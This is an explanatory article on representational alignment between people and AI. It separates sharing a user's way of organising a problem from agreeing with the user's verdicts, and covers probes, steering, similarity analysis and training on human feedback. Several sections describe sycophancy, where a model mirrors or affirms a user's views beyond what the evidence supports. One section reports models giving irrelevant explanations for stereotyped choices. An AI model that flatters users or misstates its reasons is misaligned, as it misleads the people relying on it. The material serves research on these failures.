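# Representational alignment between people and AI systems: sharing a user's way of structuring a problem versus agreeing with the user's judgments

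## Sharing a view of a problem and sharing a verdict

Representational alignment is the degree to which two agents organise the same items in the same way. The agents may be people, animals or computer systems, and the items may be anything from colours to political parties. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have long studied it under various names. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) proposed a common vocabulary for it in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*.

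People bring problems to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and often get back the conclusion they already held. A model can reach that conclusion because it organises the problem as the user does, because a different organisation happens to give the same answer, or because it repeats what the user said. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which.

### Four flats and three agents

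Suppose a user ranks rental flats by quietness alone, and a model ranks the same flats by cheapness alone. Each flat has a score out of ten on both features.

| Flat | Quietness | Cheapness | User's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

While only flats A, B and C are on the market, the user and the model both rank them in that order. When flat D, which is quiet and expensive, is added, the user ranks it second and the model ranks it last.

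A third agent has no view about flats and repeats whatever ranking the user has stated. It matches the user on all four flats, including D, so it scores more agreements than the model that ranks the cheapest flats first. The match ends if the user withholds the ranking, because the third agent then has nothing to repeat, or states it in reverse, because the third agent then puts C first. An agent that really ranked by quietness would contradict the reversed ranking.

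Here, a *representation* is how a person or model organises a matter internally: which features it distinguishes, which items it treats as alike, and what it believes causes what. The user treats A and D as similar (9 and 8 for quietness), while the model treats D as most similar to C. A *judgment* is a verdict, answer or rating on a particular question, such as "D comes second". *Divergence* is the distance between two agents' judgments on the same question, and its opposite is convergence. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguished divergence from representational misalignment and argued that either can occur without the other.

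Alignment is always relative to a set of items. Across A, B and C, the gaps between flats are the same on either feature (4 points from A to B, 3 from B to C). So even a researcher who could see exactly how similar the user and the model consider those three flats would find perfect alignment. The difference between the user and the model shows up only with a flat like D, whose gaps from the other flats are not the same on both features.

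Ratings of news outlets are a real case of the same kind. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three older models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) label 2,302 news sites reliable or unreliable from their homepages. Media Bias Fact Check, a service that rates outlets against set criteria, had graded 977 of those sites. The models labeled over 90% of its low-credibility sites unreliable and over 90% of its high-credibility sites reliable. GPT-4o mini labeled 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them almost evenly. Some of this variation comes from the set-up, since neither label fits a medium-credibility site. But the raters and the models also seem to have used different criteria. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, people used rhetorical, stylistic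 and emotional criteria, while models relied on structural traces and on words associated with reputation or ideology. In the clear cases, both sets of criteria lead to the same label. A researcher writing in Scientific American makes the broader claim that models match human responses for reasons quite unlike human reasoning, but ratings of news sites are not enough to establish that.

### When agreement is sycophantic

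Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror a user beyond what the evidence or the task warrants. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, define it as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, so a model that would have given the same answer anyway is not sycophantic. By that test, the third agent is sycophantic about every flat, while the model that ranks by cheapness is not sycophantic even about the three flats where it agrees with the user.

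The qualifier "beyond what the evidence warrants" excludes revisions based on new information. If the user has spent a night in D and reports that trains run under the window, a model that lowers its estimate of D's quietness is using that information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) treat sycophancy about facts as a failure within this generally useful process. They judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. They also point out that a model may go along with a user without having changed its own assessment.

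Choosing a flat is also partly a matter of taste. If the question is which flat this user would like best, the user's own ranking is about the best evidence available, and an agent is not wrong to repeat it. The third agent fails when the answer does not depend on what the user said, or when the user wanted a second opinion.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive affirmation of the user or the user's claims, as when a model praises the user's ranking of flats. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint in how the model frames information, with or without explicit agreement. A model that describes every flat in terms of noise, and never mentions rent because the user has not, might be showing perspective sycophancy, but it would also look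 very much like a model that shares the user's representation. To tell the two apart, one would have to remove every trace of the user's view from the conversation and see whether the model still organises its descriptions around noise.

Researchers also define sycophancy in other ways. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates factual sycophancy, in which a model stops correcting a false claim and accepts it, from opinion sycophancy, in which a model gives up a neutral position and adopts the user's opinion. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that the word is also used for endorsing a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, or for failing to question how a user has framed a request for advice. Sycophancy rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

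### Adopting a user's representation and modelling it

"Converging on the user's representation" can mean *adopting* it or *modelling* it. A system has adopted it if it comes to rank flats by quietness, as the user does, and has modelled it if it still ranks them by cheapness but can predict that this user will put D second. The second system can represent the user's view accurately and still disagree with it, for example by telling the user that D will suit them but is the worst value of the four.

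Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, distinguish the two in their list of what people should want from a machine they think with. "You understand me" covers a grasp of the user's goals, plans, limitations and beliefs, including "possibly false" beliefs. "We understand the world" covers accuracy and a shared representation of the task. These demands conflict only if understanding a belief requires holding it. When a user wrongly thinks that D is cheap, a good partner has to represent that belief without sharing it.

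One proposal for doing so, *Mind Modeling* (2026), has a system keep explicit hypotheses about what a user believes and wants, and revise them as evidence comes in. A user who puts D second might care about quiet, or might just like the street, and the system would keep both explanations until another choice favoured one. These hypotheses are judged by their accuracy. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) likewise separates how faithfully a system represents a person from how similar two systems' representations are.

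Earlier models had trouble representing a view they did not share when the view was the user's own. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to test how models handle belief and knowledge. Models scored 80.7% on tasks about a third person's beliefs and 54.4% on tasks about beliefs stated in the first person. Those models date from 2024, so the figures show that the skill can be missing but reveal little about how well current systems do.

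Modelling a user can also lead an AI system to mirror the user's views. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversation from each of 38 people and found that a model's political explanations moved towards a user's views only where the model could accurately infer them. Unlike the third agent, a model that can infer a user's verdict can mirror it without the user stating it.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

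Some researchers examine a model's internal computations to answer questions that its responses leave unsettled. A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers. Its layers then recompute the list in turn, drawing on the lists for earlier pieces of text. The numbers at each layer are the model's *activations*. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models in which each list holds 4,096 numbers.

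One can treat such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *linear direction* is a straight line of travel through that space along which some property changes. Hassani and colleagues find one for the influence of a user's opinion by running the same question twice, once with the opinion and once without, while keeping the supplied answer fixed. They subtract the second set of activations from the first and average over many such pairs:

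d = average of (h with opinion − h without opinion)

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen component of the model. Whatever the pairs have in common cancels out, leaving the shift that goes with stating the opinion.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, as it processed short stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The researchers paired the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". For every attention head, a component that carries information from one part of the text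 to another, they trained one probe to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor would think it true. Many heads carried information about what was true in the story. Most carried nothing usable about Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers identified it with over 80% accuracy. Some heads carried both kinds of information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for models that process images as well as text.

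This is a very small example of modelling without adopting, because it involves a fictional character and a single fact rather than a user's whole way of organising a problem. Holmov and colleagues come closer to the user by using probes to read what a model has inferred about the person it is talking to. They stress that the inference may not match the real person. But the attributes they read are things like education, gender and interaction style, which would not show how someone weighs quiet against rent.

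A well-known weakness of probes is that they can detect information in a model's activations that the model does not use. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), probes identified shared information across different language models with 66% accuracy, yet removing that information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions.

*Steering* addresses this by intervention. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations and checks whether the output changes. Zhu and colleagues added the direction that marks a statement as false but believed by the character. On questions about characters with false beliefs, Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66%, while adding a random direction left it at 33%. On questions about characters with true beliefs, accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such side effects are common. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute of the inferred user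 in Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the model's answers about that attribute flipped, but so did 37% of its answers about attributes they were not targeting. Hassani and colleagues try to limit side effects by subtracting the opinion direction only in proportion to how strongly it is present. Steering can show that a direction affects a behaviour, but that doesn't show that the direction affects only that behaviour.

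### What training on human feedback rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further, usually in two steps that *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference optimisation, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Often a separate preference model learns to predict people's choices and does most of the scoring. Researchers call the result an "aligned" model, but this use of the word has nothing to do with shared representations.

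The people comparing a model's answers don't see how it organised the problem. A rater who loves quiet and looks at rankings of A, B and C will reward ranking by cheapness as much as ranking by quietness, because both give the same ranking. Oktar and colleagues conclude that training on such comparisons reduces divergence, and they worry that it could leave a model badly misaligned with people while removing the disagreement that would have revealed the misalignment.

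The third agent may do better still. Earlier work reviewed by Shapira and colleagues found that both people and preference models rate responses more highly when they affirm the user, so training rewards agreement even where the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues doubt that seeking approval explains all of the resulting behaviour, and attribute much of it to the model giving the user's assertion too much weight as evidence. Under either explanation, agreement after such training is weak evidence of a shared representation.

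### Which evidence answers which question

Theoretical work can show how much a given agreement reveals, for instance which flats one would need to compare before a preference for quiet flats and a preference for cheap ones led to different choices. Comparisons of conceptual structure give direct evidence about shared organisation. Researchers ask people and models which items are alike, then compare the two patterns, commonly by representational similarity analysis. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) is useful because it reports that measure alongside simple agreement in ratings. Learning experiments test whether a shared representation has any effect, such as on how quickly one agent learns from another.

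Only studies of individual users can establish whether a model organises flats the way a particular user does, and few of them measure both the user's representation and the model's agreement with that user. Results about people in general can't settle the question. Conversation records show whether a model checks that it has understood, which is how two parties ordinarily build common ground, meaning what each takes both of them to know and accept. These records contain only what the parties wrote, so any shared way of organising flats has to be inferred.

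Behavioural tests vary the verdict that the user states and check whether the model's answer changes. They can identify the third agent, but an unchanged answer could come from ranking by quietness or from ranking by price. Activation studies test whether agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one produce different activations in the model. Experiments on users compare, for example, people who talk to an agreeing chatbot with people who talk to a neutral one. They can show whether users mistake agreement for understanding, whatever the model's own representation is.

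## Theory: what agreement shows about how two agents represent a problem

Oktar and colleagues use Galileo and Pope Urban VIII to separate two kinds of disagreement. Galileo believed that the sun is at the centre of the universe, while the Pope held that the earth is. They would probably still have agreed on the date of the next eclipse, because early sun-centred and earth-centred models made very similar predictions about what an observer on earth would see. A researcher who compared only those predictions would conclude that the two men agreed about the solar system.

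### Divergence and misalignment

Oktar and colleagues treat a belief as a *credence*, the probability that a person gives to a claim. Divergence on a claim S is the distance between two credences:

divergence = |P_Galileo(S) − P_Urban(S)|

If Galileo assigns a probability of 0.95 to the claim that the sun is at the centre and Urban assigns it 0.05, their divergence on that claim is 0.9. If they assign 0.90 and 0.88 to the claim that an eclipse will occur on a certain date, their divergence is 0.02.

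The correlation between Galileo's and Urban's ratings of how alike the heavenly bodies are would reveal their misalignment, but their eclipse predictions would not. Galileo groups the earth with Mars and Jupiter as bodies that circle the sun, while Urban groups the sun with Mars and Jupiter as bodies that circle the earth.

The correlation depends only on how the items relate to one another. Two people can therefore count as aligned even if what looks red to one looks green to the other, as long as both find red closer to purple than to green. Oktar and colleagues accept this result because such a difference does not interfere with communication.

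### Vaccine mandates and the limits of measurement

Their other main case produces all four combinations of the two measures. Suppose a researcher asks two people, Deniz and Sade, whether vaccines come from scientific research or from the pursuit of corporate profit, and then whether vaccination should be mandatory. A credence of 0.8 stands for yes and 0.2 for no.

| | Deniz: source of vaccines | Sade: source of vaccines | Deniz: mandate | Sade: mandate |
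|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, convergent | Research | Research | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Aligned, divergent | Research | Research | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Misaligned, convergent | Research | Profit | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Misaligned, divergent | Research | Profit | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Trust, which the researcher did not measure, explains how the two measures can diverge. Deniz and Sade may both believe that scientists develop vaccines but disagree about a mandate because Sade does not trust academic research. They may also have different ideas of who is responsible for vaccines yet both favour a mandate, because each trusts whoever they think is responsible.

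Oktar and colleagues would agree that a fuller measurement would have shown a difference between Deniz and Sade, since the two differ on trust. But any practical measurement covers only part of a representation, they argue, and they consider what happens at the two extremes. If a researcher could measure everything relevant to the judgment, alignment would imply convergence, provided that the two people also reasoned alike. Misalignment would still not imply divergence, as the eclipse predictions show. If the researcher measured only one component, the judgment itself, misalignment and divergence would be the same thing.

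Disagreement reveals more than agreement does about how two agents represent a problem. If two agents reason alike but give different answers, their representations must differ in some way, whereas if they give the same answer, their representations may or may not match. Agreement is stronger evidence of a match when the agents would have been unlikely to agree without one.

A person's representation of a problem produces their verdict at the moment of judgment, but over time the verdict can also shape the representation. Oktar and colleagues imagine a Republican who opposes a vaccine mandate in the middle of a debate and infers that they must value bodily autonomy. A representation that someone reports after giving a verdict may therefore be partly a product of that verdict.

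### Why one answer is not enough

One answer from each person gives a rough estimate of their divergence on a question. Estimating misalignment requires at least a pattern of divergence across a range of judgments, and at most a full simulation of how the other agent represents the task. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from six for four flats to 190 for twenty.

Oktar and colleagues give the example of a loan adviser called Logan. A single recommendation reveals little about how he thinks. But if his recommendations become more favourable as applicants' credit scores rise, he probably takes a high score as a sign of responsible habits, as most people would. If they become less favourable, he represents the problem differently.

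Repeated agreement can strengthen the evidence that a model shares a user's representation. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that the model shares their representation and that it has a different one. A model that shares it will always agree, and a model with a different one will agree three times in four. After one agreement, the probability that the model shares the representation rises from 50% to 57%, and after ten independent agreements it is about 95%. But a model that repeats whatever the user has said would also agree every time, so no number of agreements can distinguish it from a model that shares the representation.

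The calculation also assumes that the agreements are independent, which they often aren't. In natural photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together, and Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that this can hide the fact that people and image-recognition models rely on different features. The two would look more aligned than they are, no matter how many ordinary photographs were used to compare them.

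Early astronomers had the same problem. The stars look the same size all year. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre took this as confirmation, since the earth would always be equally far from the stars. Those who put the sun there also took it as confirmation, because they thought the stars were too distant for the earth's movement to make a visible difference. Astronomers could distinguish the theories by observing Venus, however. Researchers can now choose such cases deliberately by generating or selecting "controversial stimuli", the items on which two candidate representations differ most.

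Research cited by Oktar and colleagues found that tutors are fairly good at tracking which facts a pupil knows but much worse at recognising a pupil's faulty model. For example, many children think of the circulatory system as the heart and the body, with no special role for the lungs. A child with that model can still answer many questions about the heart correctly.

### Two people hear the same report

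Giving the same information to two people who disagree can drive them further apart. Oktar and colleagues argue that this can be rational if the two people represent the source of the information differently, although psychologists once took it as a sign of irrationality.

Suppose Deniz and Sade each give a claim a credence of 0.5, so that their divergence is zero. They then hear a source call the claim true. Deniz thinks the source says "true" with probability 0.8 when a claim is true and 0.2 when it is false. Sade assumes the reverse. By Bayes' rule, which gives the new credence after a piece of evidence, Deniz ends up at:

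P(claim is true | source says "true") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

For Sade the 0.8 and the 0.2 are swapped, so the result is 0.2. A second, independent report of the same kind moves the two results to about 0.94 and 0.06. Both people updated correctly on the same evidence, but they seemed to agree completely before and now disagree almost as much as possible. The same could happen to a user and a model that agree today and then read the same news article.

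Hearing more reports from the source will not help them. After the first report, Deniz expects the source to say "true" again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Sade, whose credence in the claim is now 0.2, expects the same with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. They will keep making identical predictions about the source while disagreeing about the claim.

Evidence about the source itself would help. Suppose both agree that it was right about eight of ten earlier claims. That record is 4,096 times more likely if Deniz's view of the source is correct than if Sade's is. Even if Sade had given Deniz's view only a 1% chance of being correct, she should now give it about 98%. Oktar and colleagues similarly suggest that more data on the benefits of vaccines may not persuade a person who thinks that science is corrupt, but evidence that science is relatively unbiased might.

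### What training on human feedback can hide

Oktar and colleagues worried that training on human feedback discourages disagreement without removing the misalignment behind it. In the calculation about repeated agreement, such training makes a model with a different representation more likely to agree anyway, so each agreement is weaker evidence of a shared representation.

Their example is social bias. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), language models read stories in which either of two suspicious characters might have committed a crime. When the experimenters swapped the characters' race and gender, the models consistently picked whichever character belonged to the more stereotyped group. When asked to explain their choices, the models cited irrelevant details of the story. Yet feedback training had taught models of this kind to denounce racism.

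Later studies found similar gaps. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reported that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard benchmarks but did on measures adapted from psychologists' tests of implicit association. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) compared several models and concluded that alignment training suppresses explicit bias but has a limited effect on implicit bias.

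Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after such training. In explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to assign the words "black" and "white" to such items itself. Training cut the rate of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.13%. On implicit prompts, the model associated "black" with negative items 64.1% of the time before training and 91.4% after, compared with about 50% for an unbiased model.

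That rise may partly reflect associations with the colour black rather than with race. When the researchers stated that the words were colours, the trained model scored 93.6%, close to the earlier 91.4%. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it scored 38.5%. Either way, the model's answers to explicit prompts did not predict how it would handle the implicit ones.

The implicit tests did find the associations, however, so training had made them undetectable only to someone who asks directly. The argument also doesn't establish that training causes misalignment, or how strongly it pushes models to agree with users who are wrong, which behavioural tests would need to measure. It does give a reason to want models that will still express disagreement after training. Oktar and colleagues see training such models while keeping them usable as a key research problem.

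### Whether outputs shape representations

Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that two systems can give the same outputs but have different representations. They add, however, that during learning a system's initial representations limit what it will learn to output, and what it learns to output shapes its representations. If that is right, training a model to give the answers people give might also make its representations more like theirs.

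The simplest case one can analyse is a network with two layers and no other machinery. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which such a network can solve a given task. Its output is:

y = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, W₁ turns it into an internal representation, and W₂ computes the answer from that representation. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the internal representation but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

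Suppose an agent records the quietness and cheapness of each of the four flats as a point on a plane. Flat D (quietness 8, cheapness 1) is then closest to flat B (5 and 5). If the agent multiplies every quietness score by ten, D is closest to flat A (9 and 9), because quietness now dominates the distances. As long as the next step divides the quietness scores by ten again, the agent's rankings stay the same. A researcher comparing similarities between the flats would therefore report a large change even though a user reading the rankings would notice no difference.

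Braun and colleagues proved that a network can solve its task perfectly with almost any pattern of similarities among its items. In one demonstration, they arranged the internal points into the shape of an elephant. However, the networks that best withstand noise in their weights, the numbers that make up W₁ and W₂, all have the same pattern, which the training data determine. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs did not narrow the range of possible patterns. Simulations with a more realistic network that recognises handwritten digits gave broadly similar results.

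This shows which solutions exist, but training may not be equally likely to reach all of them. Braun and colleagues note that the usual training method may favour solutions with small weights, and in their analysis these solutions have representations that the task determines. Their proof is therefore compatible with the reply by Muttenthaler and colleagues, but it rules out the assumption that correct answers alone guarantee a particular representation.

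Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, which gives far more information than a single answer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes language models. If two models in this family assign exactly the same probability to every answer for every input, their final representations must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided those representations use all available dimensions. But this transformation can stretch distances, as in the example with the flats.

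Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less about how similar two models' representations are than exactly equal ones do. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models with increasingly similar outputs. A standard measure of the difference between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001 or below. This is possible because models that put almost all their probability on one answer give tiny probabilities to the others. The standard measure gives these tiny probabilities little weight, but they carry much of the information about how a model arranges the alternatives. Someone using a chatbot to compare flats therefore has a reason to ask for the whole ranking and not just the top choice.

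Trained networks can differ in the same way. Nielsen and colleagues trained one image classifier twice. The two versions performed about equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The classifier had only two dimensions in which to arrange ten categories. Larger networks may differ less, since wider networks ended up with more similar representations in separate experiments on artificial data. But all these comparisons are between networks with the same design and training data, and a person and a language model share neither.

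There is also evidence that training on human answers can change a model's representations for the worse. An earlier draft by Oktar and colleagues cites work on image recognition in which training brought models' labels closer to people's but made their representations less like people's. Sun and colleagues found that alignment training changed how the smaller Llama 3 8B represented "black" and "white" in implicit prompts. Before training, the model treated the words as about equally likely to refer to race or colour, but afterwards it clearly favoured colour. When the researchers replaced its activations for those words with ones from a passage explicitly about race, the rate of biased associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

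The Llama result supports half of the reply, because training on outputs reshaped a representation. But the new representation left out a distinction that people would want the model to represent. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) claims that alignment training leaves the biased association "intact" while teaching the unbiased answer. The Llama result complicates that claim, because training seems to have changed what the model associated with the words.

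### Whether a model should adopt the user's representation

Even if developers could make a model organise problems exactly as its user does, it isn't obvious that they should. Oktar and colleagues expect a shared representation to help when people and AI systems work together directly. People who attach different meanings to the same words communicate less well, and team members who have seen very different data may struggle to understand one another. Experiments on how systems learn people's values test some of these benefits.

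But the user may be wrong. If a child pictures the body without working lungs, a tutor needs to model that representation without adopting it. A tutor who adopted it could no longer tell the child what was missing.

A shared representation also makes the model less useful as a check. Suppose a user and a model each overlook one mistake in ten. If their oversights are independent, together they will miss only one in a hundred. If they overlook the same mistakes because they organise the problem the same way, together they will still miss one in ten, and the model's agreement may make the user more confident.

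Oktar and colleagues refer to the benefits of "transient diversity" for problem solving, where members of a group keep different approaches for a time before they converge. They suggest that teams of people and AI systems could periodically share especially informative examples, such as typical members of a category, to keep their representations close enough for communication without making them identical.

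Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, defines alignment as "processability, not agreement". One person may see a public controversy as a safety risk, another as a civil-rights issue and a third as an economic opportunity. In Takahashi's view, each can notice errors that the others would miss, so an AI system should translate between these views and make explicit what the translation loses, without merging them. The proposal is theoretical, and the hard part is likely to be measuring what a translation loses without a neutral representation to compare it with.

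Developers would also have to decide *whose* representation to adopt. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that this choice may be implicit and may introduce biases. Adopting each user's representation avoids making one group the standard, but then every user loses the second point of view.

Adopting a user's representation probably does more harm on some questions than on others. Oktar and colleagues suggest that people may treat a matter as subjective when representations of it vary widely and nobody can show that one is better. If a user cares more about quiet than about rent, a model that compares flats by noise has made no mistake. In mathematics or finance, people can show that one representation works better than another, and a model that adopted the user's would also adopt its errors.

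## Comparing how people and models organise concepts

Researchers compare people with AI systems on at least eight dimensions, and only some of these concern representations.

| Dimension | What researchers compare | Judgments or representations? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The answers that a person and a model give to the same questions | Judgments |
| Patterns of error | Which questions each gets wrong | Judgments, though shared mistakes hint at a shared representation |
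| Confidence | Which questions each finds hard | Judgments |
| Stated reasons | The explanations each gives for an answer | Neither directly, since an explanation is a report about a representation and may be wrong |
| Similarity structure | Which items each treats as alike | Representations, inferred from many small judgments |
| Internal geometry | Distances between items in the model's activations, and people's similarity judgments | Representations |
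| Brain activity | Which items produce similar patterns in a person's brain and in the model's activations | Representations |
| Values | Which outcomes each prefers | Judgments |

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, similarly distinguish behavioural approaches, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, from representational approaches, which look inside it. Behavioural methods work even on commercial models whose internals are private. Reis and La Cava also use "representational alignment" in a slightly different sense. They ask whether a model's activations meet general expectations, such as that "bicycle" should be closer to "unicycle" than to "giraffe", not whether the activations match the representation of a particular person or group.

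Some researchers class a model's statement that a bicycle is very like a unicycle as behaviour. A single rating like this is only a judgment, but a model's ratings of many pairs show which items it groups together. Researchers can collect the same kind of ratings from people.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two agents' tables of similarities. Suppose Hana sorts animals by habitat and Karim sorts them by kinship. Each takes a dolphin, a shark, a bat and an owl, and rates how alike the animals in each of the six possible pairs are, from 0 to 10. Hana rates the dolphin and shark as similar because both live in the sea, and the bat and owl as similar because both live in woods. Karim rates the dolphin and bat as similar because both are mammals. He treats the owl as a more distant relative of both, and the shark as the most distant.

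A researcher then ranks each person's six ratings from lowest to highest. Tied pairs share the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Hana's rating | Karim's rating | Hana's rank | Karim's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, shark | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Bat, owl | 9 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Dolphin, bat | 1 | 9 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Dolphin, owl | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Shark, bat | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Shark, owl | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

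The rank correlation measures whether pairs that rank high for one person also rank high for the other. With h for Hana's ranks, k for Karim's and 3.5 as the average rank, it is:

ρ = Σ(h − 3.5)(k − 3.5) / √(Σ(h − 3.5)² × Σ(k − 3.5)²) = −1.5 / √(12 × 15) ≈ −0.11

A correlation of 1 would mean that Hana and Karim put the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that their orders are unrelated. The correlation is −0.11, so Hana's ratings are almost no help in predicting Karim's.

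But if the researcher asks which of the four animals breathes through gills, both answer "the shark". Hana knows that a dolphin is a mammal, and Karim knows that it lives in the sea. They might give the same answers throughout a long zoology quiz.

RSA does not measure why items are judged similar. Suppose a model sorts animals by colour. It puts the grey dolphin with the grey shark and the brown bat with the brown owl, so its ratings have a perfect correlation of 1 with Hana's. As with flats A, B and C, we could only distinguish the two ways of sorting by adding another item, such as a grey squirrel, which lives in the woods like the bat and the owl but has the dolphin's colour. A rank correlation also leaves out the size of the gaps between ratings.

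The method also usually assumes that similarity works like distance. Distance is the same in both directions, but someone might find a dolphin more like a shark than a shark is like a dolphin. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that people's similarity judgments break the rules that distances obey. The paper also shows that GPT-4's similarity ratings produce human-like maps of colours and consonants, although the model had no direct experience of colour or sound. Systems that learned about the items in very different ways can therefore have matching similarity structures.

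### Pairwise ratings from people and GPT models

In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to 67 words for common objects, which make 2,211 pairs. Eight people had already rated every pair for an earlier study. The researchers gave nearly the same task to a range of language models, running each one 24 times under different names, such as "Ms. Olson", to simulate 24 participants. They averaged the people's ratings into one table and each model's ratings into its own table, then correlated the tables.

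GPT-4o matched the people best, with a correlation of 0.74, followed closely by its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 reached 0.70 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.46. Leaving out the invented names raised GPT-4o's correlation to 0.76. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Some much simpler systems did nearly as well. GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors based on which words tend to appear near each other, scored 0.64. A fairly high correlation on common nouns is therefore not evidence of human-like understanding.

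The match was weaker for pictures of the objects. Depending on the set of pictures, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.55 or 0.61 with similarities derived from people's choices among images. When the model first described each picture in words and then rated its own descriptions, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.65.

### Odd-one-out choices

Rating every pair is slow, so researchers often show people three items and ask which is the odd one out. Given the dolphin, the shark and the bat, Hana would remove the bat and Karim would remove the shark. They would also disagree about two of the other three possible trios. But both would remove the shark from a trio of shark, bat and owl, Hana because it lives in the sea and Karim because it is the only fish.

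The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a set of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs. These objects make about 1.06 billion trios, and people have judged roughly 4.7 million of them. As *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out, the choices do not directly give a table of similarities. Researchers therefore use an algorithm that assigns each object a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until they predict the choices well. These lists are called an *embedding*. The usual algorithms set most of the numbers to zero and allow no negative ones, which makes it easier to see what each position in the list stands for. One position might track how animal-like an object is, and another how round it is.

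An odd-one-out choice doesn't record how hard it was. Hana's choice would look the same whether she found the bat obviously different or could barely decide. People also disagree a good deal, so no model can predict every choice. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on the THINGS choices is about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that predicts 60% of the choices is therefore close to the limit.

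### Measuring similarity in activations

Researchers who have access to a model's activations can calculate similarities without asking the model anything. *Cosine similarity* treats each item's list of numbers as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the *dot product*, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow.

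The four flats can represent a model's activations, each a vector of two scores, for quietness and cheapness. Flat A (9, 9) and flat B (5, 5) have a dot product of 90 and lengths of about 12.7 and 7.1, so their cosine similarity is 1. Flat C (2, 2) points in the same direction. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so all three count as identical, even though A is far better than C on both features. Flat D (8, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with each of them.

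Unlike cosine, the dot product takes length into account. The odd one out from B, C and D is D by cosine but C by the dot product, because B and D have the largest product (45, against 20 for B and C and 18 for C and D). The activations are the same in both cases, so the result depends partly on which measure the researcher chooses.

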